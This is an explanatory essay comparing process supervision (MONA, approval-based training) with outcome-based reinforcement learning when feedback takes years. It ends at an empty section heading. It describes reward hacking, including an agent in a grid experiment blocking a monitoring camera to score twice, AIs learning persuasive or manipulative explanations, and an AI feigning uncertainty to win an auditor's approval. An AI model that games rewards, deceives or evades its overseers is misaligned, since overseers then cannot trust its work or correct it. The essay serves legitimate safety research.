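# Does process supervision become more competitive when outcomes take years to arrive?

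## What process supervision is and why it may cost performance

Process supervision trains an AI system on an overseer's judgement of each step the system takes, without waiting to see how the step turns out. The overseer may be a person, a team or a panel with AI assistance. The main alternative, outcome-based training, rewards the system for the measured result of a whole task. Proponents of process supervision consider it safer but concede that it may produce less capable systems. This loss of capability probably varies with the task, and one argument is that it shrinks where outcomes take years to arrive, because nobody can then train on them.

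### Learning from results and learning from judgement

Both methods usually rely on reinforcement learning. An agent (the system in training) acts in a series of steps, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In a board game, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it arrives only at the end. The training algorithm passes this reward back from later steps to earlier ones to estimate which moves contributed to the result. An opening move that gains nothing at the time becomes more likely if games with that move tend to end in wins.

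The designers may choose a bad reward. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its training signal in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for the research organisation Ought in 2022, compared the two kinds of training using an AI adviser for business decisions such as trades, product launches and hiring. In the outcome-based version, developers train a neural network on business returns or another long-term metric, which favours actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each option thoroughly. A mixed version also imitates human choices, but uses an opaque predictor of long-term metrics to choose between actions that look about equally good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall somewhere between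 the outcome-based and process-based versions.

Suppose the adviser recommends a second factory. Under outcome-based training, the firm builds it, waits, and trains the adviser on the eventual returns. Under process supervision, a panel reads the recommendation and its reasons, tests them as best it can, and gives a score that week. The training algorithm can use this score even if the firm never builds the factory. The score is called approval, which means an overseer's rating of how useful a step looks for the future, given before anyone knows its consequences. Ought's process-based adviser copies its supervisor, whereas later proposals let the system suggest its own actions and reward it with approval. That leaves more room for improvement, since people can often recognise a good plan that they would not have thought of.

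A task's horizon is different from its feedback delay, though the two are easy to confuse. The horizon is the number of steps over which training passes reward back, and the feedback delay is the calendar time between an action and the outcome that would be used to grade it. A game of Go runs to about 200 moves and can be over in an afternoon, whereas hiring a manager is a single decision that may take years to evaluate.

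### Two methods under one name

The phrase "process supervision" covers two methods, which differ in how training uses the judgements. Much of the early experimental work was in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using grade-school word problems. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of them wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate full human-written solutions. Their reasoning differed more. When the final answer was right, the outcome-trained model had still made a faulty step in 19.8% of cases, against 11.4% for the imitator, though the authors warn that these estimates are noisy.

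Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They used these labels to train a process reward model, a second model that predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. When they used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions, the pick was right on 78.2% of test problems, clearly more than with a reward model trained on final answers.

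Neither Lightman and colleagues nor Uesato and colleagues trained a system to maximise the sum of its step rewards. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. When Uesato and colleagues used a process reward model in training, they treated each step as a separate episode. Later work did maximise the sum, and it was also called process supervision. David Lindner of Google DeepMind said in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP that people who now speak of process supervision for reasoning models typically mean "reward for individual steps but still optimize for the sum of them".

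In some of this work, the step reward also depends on the outcome. The method in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) scores a step in a maths solution on its own correctness, then adds a discounted bonus if the finished solution is right. When agents take actions rather than write proofs, nobody can directly check whether a given action was correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that reward models must then estimate this from eventual outcomes. A process reward model built this way does not help a developer whose outcomes have not yet arrived.

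A separate line of work in AI safety also judges single steps but does not sum those judgements. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which at each moment take the action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, by Steven Byrnes, reconstructs a later account by Holden Karnofsky. In this account, the system may think for hours in a sealed environment, in ways nobody can inspect, before it proposes a step such as sending a particular email. Auditors halt the process for a sample of these proposals and judge how reasonable each step looks without carrying it out. They use their verdict to update only the thinking that produced that proposal, and no training signal passes back through real-world consequences. Byrnes distinguishes this from Ought's version, which he reads as depending on limits to opaque computation,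 with tasks split into pieces that people can follow.

The most exact formulation of process supervision is Google DeepMind's *MONA*, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025). Myopic optimisation trains each step only on its own reward, so later rewards do not reinforce earlier steps. The approval is non-myopic because, when scoring a step, the overseer considers what it will be useful for later. From here on, "process supervision" means this combination, except where summed step rewards are mentioned explicitly.

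### The two objectives

In lightly simplified notation, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^{2}\, r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_{T}\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a$ is an action open to the agent, and $\pi$ is the policy, so $\pi(s_i)$ is the action it selects. The operator $\arg\max$ picks the action that maximizes the expression that follows. The immediate reward is $r(s_i,a)$, and the sum in square brackets adds up the later rewards, from $r_{i+1}$ to $r_{T}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the world and the agent's own later choices might go.

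The MONA objective is shorter:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is still the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The formula no longer includes the sum over later steps, so the future counts only to the extent that the overseer foresees it. Most of the business adviser's intermediate steps, such as recommending a market survey, would earn no immediate reward, so approval would be the only signal for them.

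An example with invented numbers illustrates the change. The adviser first recommends how the firm should measure the success of a product launch, then recommends the details of the launch. A strict measure counts sales net of returns, while a loose one counts every order. The overseer finds the loose measure slightly odd but suspects nothing, and scores it 0.5 and the strict one 0.7. At the second step, the launch earns 1.0 by the loose measure and 0.6 by the strict one. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting adds the scores from both steps, so it favors the loose measure (0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5) over the strict one (0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3). MONA uses only the overseer's scores to train the first step, so it favors the strict measure (0.7 against 0.5).

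The overseer gave the same scores in both cases and never detected a scheme. The core of the safety argument is that a step gains nothing from setting up a later reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove formally that an ordinary agent can gain by choosing actions that influence any later situation or reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only through the present situation, its immediate reward and the approval it receives.

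The example depends on the gap between 0.5 and 0.7. If the overseer had scored the two measures equally, MONA would not have pushed the model toward either one, and the model's habits from before this training would have determined which it chose. When Filan pressed Lindner on this point, Lindner answered that the opening moves of a reward hack tend to look strange to someone who is thinking about the task, and that even a noisy overseer will mark them down a little. That is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

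Approval also has to stay independent of results. If the overseer waited for the final reward and computed approval from it, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between that extreme and a very cautious one, in which the overseer approves only steps that fit a plan the overseer could complete alone. They expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action is, assuming the agent carries on from there. The overseer can also get the forecast from a prediction market or a commissioned research project. This allows cleverer strategies, but the forecasters may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack.

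### What process supervision does not prevent

Reward hacking within a single step is still possible. The adviser can learn to write recommendations that look better than they are, because persuasive writing raises approval at that step. Byrnes expects the explanations attached to proposals to grow more elaborate under training and to gradually turn into manipulation, even disinformation, wherever auditors cannot check them. He thinks this is much less dangerous than a system that learns to seize resources in the world. Summed step rewards have the same weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that models trained directly on the scores of a process reward model can exploit the reward model's flaws instead of reasoning better.

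How much room this leaves depends on the size of a step. An adviser that proposes a five-year strategy as a single step can hide much more in it than one that proposes one hire at a time. Lindner recommends using the largest step within which the system could not do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. Developers can also relax the myopia by training the agent to optimize a few steps ahead, which tends to make it more capable but also to leave more room for multi-step hacks.

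Process supervision also does not remove goals the system already has. A model may have picked up goals in earlier training and may pursue them through steps that each look sensible. MONA removes one incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it does more.

### The competitiveness cost

Process supervision is uncompetitive to the extent that a process-supervised system performs worse than the best rival system someone could build for the same task. An ideal adviser who knows the future doesn't count as a rival, because no one could build it. So if every available method is poor at a task, process supervision can be poor at it too and still be competitive.

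OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) calls the performance lost to a safer method an "alignment tax", and warns that any such tax may hinder adoption because developers feel pressure to deploy the most capable model. OpenAI reported a negative tax in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. But that result concerns the reward models of Lightman and colleagues, which learned from step labels and then ranked finished solutions, so it does not measure how much performance is lost to myopic optimisation. Byrnes, writing about Karnofsky's version, expects a "potentially infinite" tax for very advanced systems, meaning that they could achieve nothing of significance. He bases this on his own view of how such systems will work and allows that it may not apply to language models.

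There is a general reason to expect process supervision to reduce performance somewhat. Ought conceded that if you took a system built from steps people understand and adjusted everything to improve its results on one metric, you could almost always do better, at least on that metric. Process supervision also requires people to know more. Engineers can optimise a chip layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but to judge each design decision they would need detailed expert knowledge of chip design, as Uesato and colleagues point out.

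How much performance is lost depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find an optimal policy if approval equalled the expected future reward under the best possible policy. They also consider the more realistic case of a fallible expert, where approval equals the expected reward if the expert took over after the current step. The agent then picks the best action given that follow-up, which is never worse than the expert's own choice, so the resulting policy gets at least as much expected reward as the expert from any starting point. An agent trained with process supervision can therefore, in principle, outperform its overseer. However, both proofs assume that the approval scores are accurate, and an overseer who misjudges where an action leads will train the agent to make the same mistake.

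The standard example of what process supervision may lose is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to expert observers, who understood only later that it was brilliant. AlphaGo had learned through reinforcement learning on wins and losses. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain with MONA, because its foresight surprised the people whose approval would have been needed to reward it.

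Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that this is a good example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo made the move, and when he came back he thought about it for a long time rather than dismissing it. Commentators found it unusual but partly saw the point. Filan guesses that a strong amateur would have scored the move low and a top professional might have scored it high. Lindner adds that a team of experts debating it might have approved. Filan offers better examples, which are opening moves that seem wrong until you play the position forward about ten moves. If he is right, the performance loss depends heavily on who the overseer is and how far ahead they can look.

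Go is also unusually well suited to outcome-based training. The rules determine who has won, so a baffling strategy that keeps winning must be a good one. Where the reward is only roughly right, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a real discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose capacity for harm they judged limited. AlphaGo's games also ended quickly, so it could learn from a great many of them. An AI adviser on factories and senior hires would have to wait years for each result, and then rely on whatever measure of success the firm had chosen.

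## The case that slow outcomes shrink the cost

A panel can score the adviser's factory recommendation within the week, however long the factory takes to pay off. Ought gave this as one of its two reasons for preferring process supervision, along with safety. It said outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather for work such as public policy, institutional planning, AI alignment research, and forecasts years or decades ahead, including forecasts of the long-term consequences of vaccines. Developers can much more easily gather data on what keeps people watching videos or what persuades them in a short conversation. Ought worried that AI would get good at persuasion well before it got good at policy.

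People sometimes reach sound conclusions without seeing outcomes. Ought's examples are the engineers who expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, and the archaeologists who date the first stone tools by the age of the surrounding sediment, which they estimate from minerals that preserve the past state of the earth's magnetic field. Both groups rely on parts that someone can check sooner, such as a module on a test bench or a mineral sample in a laboratory. Ought therefore sees the central problem as breaking long tasks into short pieces that people can judge separately. The examples are weaker evidence that people can reach sound conclusions on tasks that don't divide this way.

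Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable "when outcome evaluations are imperfect" and when developers do not trust their own ability to judge the steps along the way. An imperfect evaluation isn't necessarily a slow one. A diner's rating of a restaurant tip arrives within hours but may be a poor guide to whether the tip was good. A patient's survival ten years after treatment is a slow result that almost nobody would dispute, but a developer who has to train a medical adviser this year can't use it and has to grade the treatment by something available sooner, such as a blood test. A long delay therefore leaves the developer with an imperfect measure for training even when a nearly perfect one exists.

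Neither Ought nor Farquhar and colleagues conclude that process supervision gives up less performance in slow domains. Ought even describes a future in which developers have "highly effective systems optimizing for flawed objectives", which would be unsafe but hard to compete with. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines the two claims.

### Three premises

The true outcome of a task is the long-run result that people want from it, such as patients' survival. A proxy is any signal that a developer uses in its place. Early measurable results like the blood test are proxies (this kind is called a short-run measure), and so is approval. The argument then runs:

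1. When true outcomes take years to arrive, developers can hardly train on them.
2. Developers who reject process supervision must therefore train on proxies as well.
3. Approval is not much worse as a training signal than the proxies those developers would use.

If all three hold, a process-supervised system should trail its best rival by less in a slow domain than in a fast one.

Delay does not necessarily force developers to use proxies, since they might get true outcomes from records of past decisions or simulate them. The claim about approval most needs evidence, and calculations about delay cannot settle it.

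In a slow domain, a rival firm can choose among several proxies for the outcome. It could train its business adviser on first-quarter sales, a forecasting model's estimate of five-year returns, or customers' ratings of finished plans. It could also run ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum of the same approval scores that the process-supervised system uses. In that case, the two systems would have the same information, and the rival's would differ only in passing reward back from later steps to earlier ones.

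Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison in their main experiments, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning identical supervision. In a coding experiment, they deliberately left the reward incomplete. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward but produced code that did worse on a separate set of good tests. So when neither method can train on the true outcome, the myopic one does not always lose. The evidence is slight, though, because the task had only two steps and no calendar delay, and the researchers designed it to invite reward hacking.

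### The cost at a given delay

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes imagines the best rival as the work of a team that may do whatever makes the most powerful AI. What such a team can do depends on how long it has to wait for results, so the competitiveness cost depends on the feedback delay $d$:

$$C(d) = V_R(d) - V_P(d), \qquad V_R(d) = \max_{m \in F(d)} V_m(d)$$

Here $V_P(d)$ is the value of the process-supervised system at delay $d$, and $V_R(d)$ is the value of the best rival, both measured by true outcomes. The rival team picks the best method from $F(d)$, the set of rival methods feasible at that delay. As the delay grows, training on true outcomes eventually drops out of $F(d)$, and the team has to choose from the remaining methods.

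As an invented example, in a fast domain such as choosing which advertisement to show, the best rival is worth 100 and the process-supervised system 80, so the cost is 20. In a slow domain such as choosing factory sites, the rival is worth only 55 because it no longer has the true outcomes. The process-supervised system is worth 50 because overseers judge factory sites less well than advertisements, so the cost falls to 5.

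Now suppose that overseers are much worse at judging factory sites than that, so that the process-supervised system gets 30. The cost is then 25, which is higher than in the fast domain, even though the rival has lost just as much as before. For any two domains, the change in cost is

$$C_{\text{slow}} - C_{\text{fast}} = (\text{fall in } V_P) - (\text{fall in } V_R)$$

This comes to 30 − 45 = −15 in the first case and 50 − 45 = +5 in the second. The argument therefore works only if slow outcomes hurt outcome-based training more than they hurt process supervision. They hurt process supervision too, because overseers also learn their job from results, and they see few results in a slow domain.

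The gap between the two systems can also shrink in points while growing as a percentage. If the rival were worth 20 in the slow domain and the process-supervised system 12, the gap would be only 8 points, but that would be 40% of the rival's value, compared with 20% in the fast domain. If zero means having no adviser, a customer choosing between the two systems might reasonably care more about the percentage.

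Customers also can't see true values until years later, so they have to compare the two systems on proxies. A rival trained on first-quarter sales will probably look better on first-quarter sales. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will earn less of the measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition". A firm that uses process supervision could therefore lose customers for years to a rival that is no better. The formula doesn't capture this commercial disadvantage, which long delays probably make worse.

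### How many rounds of feedback fit

Outcome-based training works in rounds: the system acts, the results come in, and the next round begins with an updated policy. If a training run lasts for a time $T$, and each round takes the feedback delay $d$ plus some computing time $c$, the number of complete rounds is

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{T}{d + c} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With computing time set to zero, the numbers are as follows.

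| Feedback delay | Rounds in a 90-day training run | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 129,600 | about 5.3 million |
| One day | 90 | about 3,650 |
| One year | 0 | 10 |
| Five years | 0 | 2 |

Computing time substantially reduces the number of rounds only when the delay is short. If each round needs an hour of computing, the 129,600 rounds at a one-minute delay fall to 2,124, while the 90 rounds at a one-day delay fall only to 86. So faster chips would help a great deal when outcomes take a minute to arrive, but hardly at all when they take a year.

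Outcome delays much shorter than a year can also limit training. In a 90-day run, a method that needs 1,000 rounds can tolerate a delay of about two hours per round, and a method that needs only ten can tolerate nine days. The number of rounds a real task needs has to be measured, and it depends on how good the model is at the start. A model that starts close to a good policy might need very few.

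Approval also takes time, though usually less than waiting for the outcome. In his 2025 interview with Filan, Lindner described letting an agent work for an hour and then asking whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the final result. That makes each round about 24 times shorter. If a factory's results take five years to arrive and a panel needs a week to judge the plan, each round is about 260 times shorter, but the 90-day run still has room for only 12 rounds. If the panel's judgment were replaced by a commissioned research project that took two months, the run would have room for only one.

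Developers can avoid this limit on rounds by training a reward model on the panel's past scores and using it to score new steps in seconds. The agent then learns to get high scores from the reward model, which may have learned the panel's judgement imperfectly. The limit therefore somewhat constrains process supervision too, because the most careful forms of approval are also the slowest.

### Running many trials at once

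A developer facing a one-year delay could run thousands of trials in parallel. A retail chain, for example, might try the adviser's recommendations in 10,000 shops and have 10,000 results a year later. That is plenty of data, but it all comes from one round with the policy the chain started with, so it doesn't show how the updated policy's recommendations would turn out.

How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose a plan has ten stages with four options at each, only one option per stage is right, and a plan fails at its first wrong stage, which the firm can see. With ten rounds, the firm can try four plans per round and find the right option for one more stage each time, for 40 trials in all. With one round, it would have to try all 1,048,576 possible plans to be certain of including the right one. If each outcome takes a year to arrive, the 40 trials take ten years.

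Few real tasks are as harsh as this. If every stage contributed to the result independently, one well-designed batch of trials could be enough. A single batch also works if it includes many examples of what a good policy would do. But the batch comes from the current policy or from people, so it will contain few of the surprising strategies that are the main attraction of outcome-based training. A system is more likely to find such strategies over many rounds, as it builds on its earlier discoveries.

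Instead of sitting idle between rounds, the firm could have the adviser make a recommendation every day, and from the second year onwards a result would arrive every day too. Updates would then be as frequent as with no delay, but each would concern a decision made a year earlier. Joulani, György and Szepesvári analysed this kind of learning in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013). They measured its quality by regret, the gap between the total reward the learner collects and the total it would have collected by always choosing the best single option.

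The effect of delay on regret depends on how stable the world is. If each option's results come from a fixed probability distribution, delay adds an amount of regret that depends on how many results are outstanding at once, which is at most 365 in this example. That amount does not keep growing over the years. If the results can change in any way, even as an opponent might choose them, delay multiplies the regret.

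The reason for the multiplication is easiest to see from a simple way of coping with delay. The firm runs 366 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy sees the result of its last decision before its next turn. Many standard learners guarantee a regret of at most $k\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ decisions, for some constant $k$. Each copy makes $n/366$ of the decisions, so the total guarantee is

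$$366 \cdot k\sqrt{\frac{n}{366}} = k\sqrt{366\,n}$$

which is about 19 times the original one. Business decisions probably lie between the two cases, since markets shift but seldom in the worst possible way.

These results are evidence against any claim that slow outcomes are impossible to learn from. An insurer that logs its decisions for thirty years in a fairly stable market can learn a lot from outcomes that take one year, because the initial wait for feedback is a small part of the total. A developer with a 90-day run would get no feedback before the run ended. The premise that delay rules out training on true outcomes therefore holds for a developer who starts with no records, but it is much weaker for one who can get the insurer's.

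Developers also keep replacing the model they train. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that when his team began the MONA work, more than a year earlier, language-model agents did not explore sensibly enough for reinforcement learning to improve them in realistic settings. He expected the same experiments to be much easier by the time of the interview. If a year or so can make that much difference, then by the time a five-year result arrives, nobody will still be training the system that gave the advice. A newer system can still learn from the result which factory sites prospered, but the result is little help in judging the newer system's own recommendations, which the old system might never have made.

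### Delay, horizon, noise and expense

Besides feedback delay and horizon, noise and expense can make a task hard to learn from outcomes. Choosing an advertisement takes one step and gives a result in seconds, but the result is noisy because a person's click depends on much besides the advertisement. A rocket launch succeeds or fails within minutes but is very expensive to repeat. When a company hires a senior manager, the outcome is noisy, expensive and long delayed.

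Developers have different remedies for each difficulty, and they can reduce noise by running more trials. Suppose a new hiring rule raises the share of managers who succeed from 50% to 55%. By the standard formula, a company needs about 1,560 hires under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A very large employer could make all 3,120 hires at once and learn the answer in one round. An employer that hires 300 managers a year would need more than ten years to make the hires, and would then have to wait for the last results. Rare decisions can therefore delay learning in much the same way as slow outcomes.

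More money can overcome expense, at least up to a point, and better algorithms for working out which steps deserve credit can overcome a long horizon. The only direct remedy for a long delay is to wait. Every other remedy uses either a different signal or outcomes that someone has already waited for.

MONA combines myopic optimisation, which shortens the horizon, with approval, which removes the delay. Myopic optimisation alone would not help with slow outcomes, because the immediate reward for a step such as "build the factory" might itself take five years to measure.

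The wait grows if developers relax the myopia and let the agent optimise a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues' objective for this, in lightly simplified notation, is

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^{I}_{j}\right] + r^{A}_{i+M+1}\right)$$

where $M$ sets how many further steps of real reward count before approval takes over. The developer has to wait for all of those rewards before it can use the signal. If each step takes a week to play out, setting $M$ to 0 allows 12 rounds in a 90-day run, and setting it to 2 allows four. If each step takes a year, the run has no time for any real rewards, and the developer has to rely on approval or some other proxy from the start. A developer with no interest in safety would face the same restriction, which is what the argument for slow domains requires.

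One of MONA's experiments suggests a difficulty here. In a small simulated grid monitored by a camera, an agent with two blocks was supposed to push only one into a hole. It could cheat by blocking the camera with one block and then scoring with both. Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent optimised, and separately added random noise to the approval. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent did the task properly. As the approval became noisier, the agent had to optimise further ahead to perform well, but it cheated again if it optimised too far ahead.

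So on the grid, real rewards could make up for poor approval, and they were available at once. In a slow domain, each further step of real reward takes months or years, and a developer whose overseers judge badly can't wait that long for the correction. In this way, process supervision could lose more than its rivals as outcomes slow down. However, the grid is a toy environment, and a rival that relies on a poor short-run measure would have much the same problem.

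### Results on long tasks

Theorists have studied the number of steps in a task much more than the time its outcome takes to arrive. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that learning from a single reward at the end of a long task is less difficult than researchers had generally assumed. Researchers had expected it to be much harder than learning from a reward at every step, because two options at each of 30 steps give more than a billion possible sequences, and no dataset could contain a reasonable share of them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use "process supervision" to mean summed step rewards.

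Jia and colleagues prove that learning from final rewards takes more examples than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon, the number of steps in the task. If that factor were the square of the horizon, it would be 900 for a task of 30 steps. The theorem assumes that the situations and actions a good policy would encounter each appear in the data reasonably often, but it does not require the data to cover whole sequences. The key lemma relates errors about whole sequences to errors about single steps, so a learner can treat a dataset with only final rewards much like one with a reward at each step. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap between the two kinds of training probably comes from the algorithms.

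In this analysis, every example in the dataset already includes its final reward, so a thousand finished projects count the same whether each took a minute or ten years. The coverage assumption is also harder to satisfy when outcomes are slow, because the data then comes from a few rounds of old policies, or from people, and may contain little of what a better policy would do.

Jia and colleagues also prove that any policy's advantage can serve as an optimal reward for single steps. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. This result would let developers replace human step labels with labels computed from outcomes. One common way to estimate an advantage is to continue from the step many times and record how each attempt ends. Each attempt takes seconds for a mathematics problem but five years for the factory.

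The theorem applies to data that somebody has already collected. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, covers an agent that learns by acting and sees only a final reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm whose required number of attempts grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^{3}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

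where $H$ is the horizon, $\varepsilon$ is the error that the developer will tolerate, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard it is to cover the task's situations with data. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by eight, and halving the tolerated error multiplies it by four. A summary by IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics research based at MIT, adds that for some problems learning from final rewards alone is exponentially harder than learning from step rewards.

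For those problems, step-level feedback has an advantage even when results arrive immediately. For the others, having many steps doesn't put outcome-based training at a severe statistical disadvantage, so it isn't enough by itself to favour process supervision. The bound also counts attempts, not days. An agent making 1,000 attempts in sequence would need about eight hours if each took half a minute, but a thousand years if each took a year.

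## The case that the cost stays high however slow the outcomes

When outcomes are slow, outcome-based training has to do without true results, but that only helps process supervision if those results were what made outcome-based training better. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes traces much of process supervision's disadvantage to the overseer, who judges one step at a time and usually knows less about the project than the system doing the work. If that is the main problem, a firm loses about as much by choosing process supervision whether results take ten minutes or ten years.

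Byrnes asks the reader to imagine working on a project without caring at all whether it succeeds. You write each email convinced that the world will end just before you press Send, and that your boss will then judge you on how sensible the email looked. When the world doesn't end, you believe the same thing about the next email. No real employee is like this, because even a lazy one knows there is a meeting next week. Companies get good work from people whose managers approve their plans in advance, but those people also care a little about what happens afterwards, so this is weak evidence for process supervision.

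Byrnes gives three reasons to expect a heavy loss, but he was writing about advanced AI in general, not slow domains. To see which reasons apply to slow domains, we can ask whether the rival would still do better with only the signals available there: early measurements, ratings of finished work, or the sum of the overseer's own step scores.

### Missing context

Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor would need to know a lot about the state of the design, aerospace engineering and metallurgy to see that. Byrnes also argues that, since the AI has no stake in the project, the auditor must be able to distinguish the one proposal that advances the project from a thousand, or a million, that look much like it, rather than just confirm that a good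 proposal is reasonable.

A rough calculation makes this look a little less hopeless. It assumes that the random error in every score follows the same normal distribution. To have about an even chance of scoring highest among 1,000 proposals, the useful one must exceed the others in real merit by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error, compared with about 4.9 among a million. So with a thousand times as many competitors, the scores need to be only about 1.5 times as precise, and averaging several auditors' scores reduces random error. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the auditors share, and if none of them has followed the project, they will probably share several.

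Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the boss had run it herself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent at least matches its expert overseer, but this doesn't rule out Byrnes's prediction. They assume accurate approval scores, which an auditor who arrives in the middle of a project can't give.

The auditor could catch up, but Byrnes thinks this might mean redoing a large part of the work. In a project of 1,000 steps, auditing 1% of them means ten audits. If each audit requires redoing everything up to that step, and the audits are spread evenly across the project, the auditors do about 5,000 steps of work, or five times the project itself. An overseer who read along from the start would do much less work because they would absorb the context only once, but it's hard to read along with a system that may think for hours in private.

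None of this depends on fast outcomes. If the rival team trains on an early measurement, such as whether a bolt survives a load test, the grader doesn't need to know the project's history, so the rival keeps its advantage even if the aeroplane's safety record takes twenty years to establish. A rival that sums the same overseer's step scores keeps less of that advantage, because the overseer still doesn't know the history when scoring each step. But if the overseer gives the email 0.3, and the supplier's reply then prompts a redesign that the overseer scores at 0.9, summing the scores still gives the email some credit for the redesign.

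Missing context is a serious problem for process supervision in some slow domains and a small one in others, because the amount of context a project builds up depends more on the number of steps than on the wait for results. A company may need five years to find out whether it hired the right senior manager, but a panel can read everything relevant to the decision in a day or two. An aircraft programme is also slow, but it has thousands of steps that depend on one another, so its reviewers need far more context.

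### Steps taken to gain information

In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI is trying to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. It reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure. Training reinforces whatever text scores best, so if saying it is unsure gets purchases approved, the AI may learn to say so even about things it already knows.

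The auditor can ask whether a person would be unsure in the AI's place, but this is a poor guide to whether the AI is unsure. The AI may have settled the matter earlier in the project, or the auditor may know the answer from experience the AI lacks. Training can therefore produce an AI that seeks information when an auditor would expect it to be confused, rather than when it is confused. Byrnes grants that a good enough way of reading the AI's internal states would solve the problem, but he assumes nobody has one.

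How much this costs depends on the price of the information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong intensity limit leads to a $10,000 redesign and that the standard would always prevent the mistake. In half of cases the AI has a 40% chance of being wrong, and in the other half it has a 1% chance. The table compares buying the standard only when the AI is in real doubt with always buying it. An auditor who can't tell the two cases apart might end up encouraging the AI to always buy.

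| Price of the information | Average gain from buying only when in doubt | Average gain from always buying |
|---|---|---|
| $225 | $1,887.50 | $1,825 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $50 |

The auditor's ignorance hardly matters when the information costs $225, but it wastes almost the whole gain when the information costs $2,000, as a laboratory test might. Domains with slow outcomes often require expensive information, such as results from a pilot plant or a year of market trials.

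The rival could learn the better policy without true outcomes. Its developers could train it on whether the finished design passes a safety review, minus what it spent. Buying information when in real doubt would raise the pass rate, while needless purchases would only add to spending, so ordinary reinforcement learning would gradually encourage the first and discourage the second. This requires a result that comes after the purchase, depends on the information bought, and arrives during training, but that result can come before the true outcome.

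The rival does lose its advantage when information improves only the true outcome. Suppose the business adviser could propose a two-year pilot to find out whether a new material will last twenty years. A rival trained on first-quarter sales would learn to skip the pilot, which costs money now and earns nothing that quarter. An overseer who understood the reason for the pilot might approve it, so process supervision could be more competitive for information of this kind.

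### Good moves that nobody can explain

Byrnes's remaining reason is that process supervision rules out good actions whose reasons people can't follow, such as AlphaGo's move 37. He thinks thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

This loss depends heavily on outcomes, because AlphaGo needed wins and losses to learn which baffling moves were good. A factory adviser trained on first-quarter sales would also learn to make baffling recommendations, but training would keep the ones that raised first-quarter sales, whether or not the factories later prospered. When the true outcome is ten years away, a system trained on early results can produce more unexplained moves than a process-supervised system, but it can't learn which of them are good.

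Some of the advantage remains, because long projects contain problems whose solutions can be tested quickly. An AI could use wind-tunnel tests or simulations to learn a wing shape that works for reasons no engineer can state. MONA can use some of these results too, since its objective includes an immediate reward as well as approval, and a test completed within the step can supply that reward. But a strictly myopic agent can't learn this way to take a puzzling step whose benefit appears only several steps later.

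### Results that arrive along the way

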